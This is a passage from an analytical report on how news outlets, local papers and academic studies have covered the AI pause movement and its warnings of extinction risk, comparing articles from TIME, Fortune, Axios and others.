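These five articles show what a reader could learn about the movement at different times.

| Article | Pause groups named | Demand | Treatment of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, May 2024 | PauseAI | A freeze until companies accept safety evaluations | Experts' warnings, with Yann LeCun's disagreement |
| Fortune, April 2026 | PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI | To halt "dangerous frontier AI", without details | No AI researcher quoted |
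| Axios, September 2026 | None | Only Bernie Sanders's proposed ban | Insiders' estimates, explained but with no sceptic |
| Gizmodo, September 2026 | None | None | Mockery, plus a note that the warning was not new |
| Foot, September 2026 | PauseAI UK | Not to develop the next generation of AI | A campaigner's answer to sceptics |

The two reports from protests, by TIME and Foot, best explained what a pause group wanted. Five articles are too few to prove much, but this is probably because reporters at a protest talk to protesters, while those covering a resignation look for people inside the industry. In 2024, TIME reported the demand of 20 protesters in London. Far more people were reading about extinction in September 2026, but those who relied on Axios or Gizmodo would not have learned that there were groups they could join.

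None of the five did much to test whether the risk was real. TIME came closest, reporting that LeCun disagreed with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Journalists can't settle a question that divides experts, but they can quote someone who thinks the danger is small or compare one person's estimate with a survey. A reader who saw only Hubinger's figure might not know that it was well above the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

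### Local, foreign and partisan outlets

Local newspapers have given campaigners more room to explain themselves. In Westminster Extra, Foot reported the argument of Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK that a pause is an easier request than action on climate change, because nobody has to stop using energy. Miller also said it was "totally understandable" that people suspected a marketing stunt. But Foot wrote of a 10% chance of extinction "by the end of the decade". This combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's shorter deadline, producing a more alarming forecast than either man made.

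IBTimes UK covered the same week's protests at Downing Street more cautiously, stating in its subheading that experts were split on how likely the danger was and when it might come. It described the demand as "tougher controls", which could mean something much weaker than a pause. The article used a stock photograph, so its writer may not have attended the protests.

The German regional paper Walsroder Zeitung used a rally in Berlin to ask why so few people protest about AI. Its article *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026) profiled the activist Benjamin Schmidt, who compared AI to the spell in Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a pupil releases a power he cannot control. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, convinced Schmidt that such AI might be close. Campaigners usually mention AlphaFold as an example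 of the specialised systems that a pause would not affect.

An outlet's political leaning is a poor guide to how it treats the movement. On the left, Jacobin called warnings of extinction a sales pitch, while Common Dreams highlighted a poll showing that most Americans shared the fear. City Journal saw Stop AI as a danger, but UnHerd, a British site that publishes many critics of the liberal left, ran a sympathetic profile of the group's other founder, Guido Reichstadter. Farahn Morgan's article described him at the start of his hunger strike with a folding chair and a chalkboard, looking calm and "almost frail" beneath Anthropic's ten-storey headquarters. The headline called the campaigners a "resistance".

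The specialist newsletter Transformer has distinguished between the groups better than most of the press. Its guide to AI protesters described Stop AI as "extremely adversarial" towards the rest of the AI safety community. Transformer reported that turnout at the London march of February 2026 was tiny by London standards but far larger than at PauseAI's protest the previous summer. Its readers, though, are mostly people who already follow AI policy.

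### What systematic studies have found

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the most relevant content analysis. It covers English-language articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to find 36,793 descriptions of harm in 12,385 articles and sort them into seven categories. The model did well when they checked it against samples they had labelled themselves.

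The American articles covered extinction less often than social, economic or environmental harm (37%) or deliberate misuse (31%). Twenty percent covered failures and limits of AI safety, a category that includes extinction but also chatbots with weak safeguards.

In writing about that category, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on AI that might "annihilate" humankind or escape control, while left-leaning ones concentrated on systems that were unreliable or easy to misuse. This finding rests on examples rather than a count, and only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from outlets rated as right-leaning. It also fits poorly with later polls, in which worry about extinction grew among liberals but not conservatives, so the outlets that stressed extinction do not seem to have made their readers more afraid of it.

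The same three researchers used similar methods on 27 countries in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). Existential risk came fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risk. The two studies cover the same period and probably share many articles, so the second adds geographical range more than independent confirmation. Both also leave out most paywalled articles, so they probably miss a lot of the longer reporting in newspapers and magazines.

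Smaller studies also suggest that the press has not been preoccupied with extinction. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that three leading American dailies were generally cautious and wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit found frequent comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. All three papers also tended to present AI's spread as inevitable, while leaving open where it would lead.

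That assumption is a problem for a movement whose whole case is that governments can stop. But public debate has included the question of whether to stop. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined 57 interviews with AI professionals and a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024. They identified three main debates about AI, one of them largely about whether to slow its development or speed it up.

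The number of articles about extinction would be a poor measure of changes in attitude. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found a rise in AI coverage after November 2022 large enough that almost any related topic would have received more space. Most of this research also ends in 2023 or 2024, before the attack on Altman's home and Coxon's resignation.

There is also no good evidence on how mocking or alarming language affects readers. For their experiments on headlines about AI, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times. This made the comparison between topics fairer, but removed differences in tone such as those between Axios and Gizmodo.

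### Complaints about the coverage

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Fortune that she felt "really smeared" by questions about the attack on Altman's home. She pointed out that the suspect had posted on a global server that her organisation did not use for organising. Fortune printed her complaint and explanation, and the last criticism in the article came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who said the groups could still radicalise people. Reporters reasonably asked about a suspect who had posted on PauseAI's server, but the headline made the connection look closer than the article showed. Elmore expects the problem to fade as the public learns more and finds it harder to paint everyone "with one brush".

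After the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "doomer posting", Coxon told TIME that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane" because the heads of AI companies had publicly said similar things. Lorenz's main criticism, which Forlini quoted with approval, was that Coxon was frightening people without giving specific instances of negligence. His reply did not address this. Executives' statements show that the fear is common in the industry, but a reporter would still need documents or witnesses to show that a company had behaved recklessly.

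Academics and media critics have faulted the press for both alarmism and deference to industry. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* objected to sensational stories about killer robots and "wild claims" about existential risk. Magalhães thought journalists had served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and should have given more space to people who call for "radical resistance". Pause campaigners would also reject the idea that AI is inevitable, though many of the people he has in mind probably care more about present harms than about extinction.

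ControlAI has sponsored online videos to reach people without relying on press coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described how AI safety groups were working with popular science presenters and other online creators. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. Sponsorship lets a group explain its demand in full, which few news reports do, but viewers have less reason to trust a sponsored video than an independent report.
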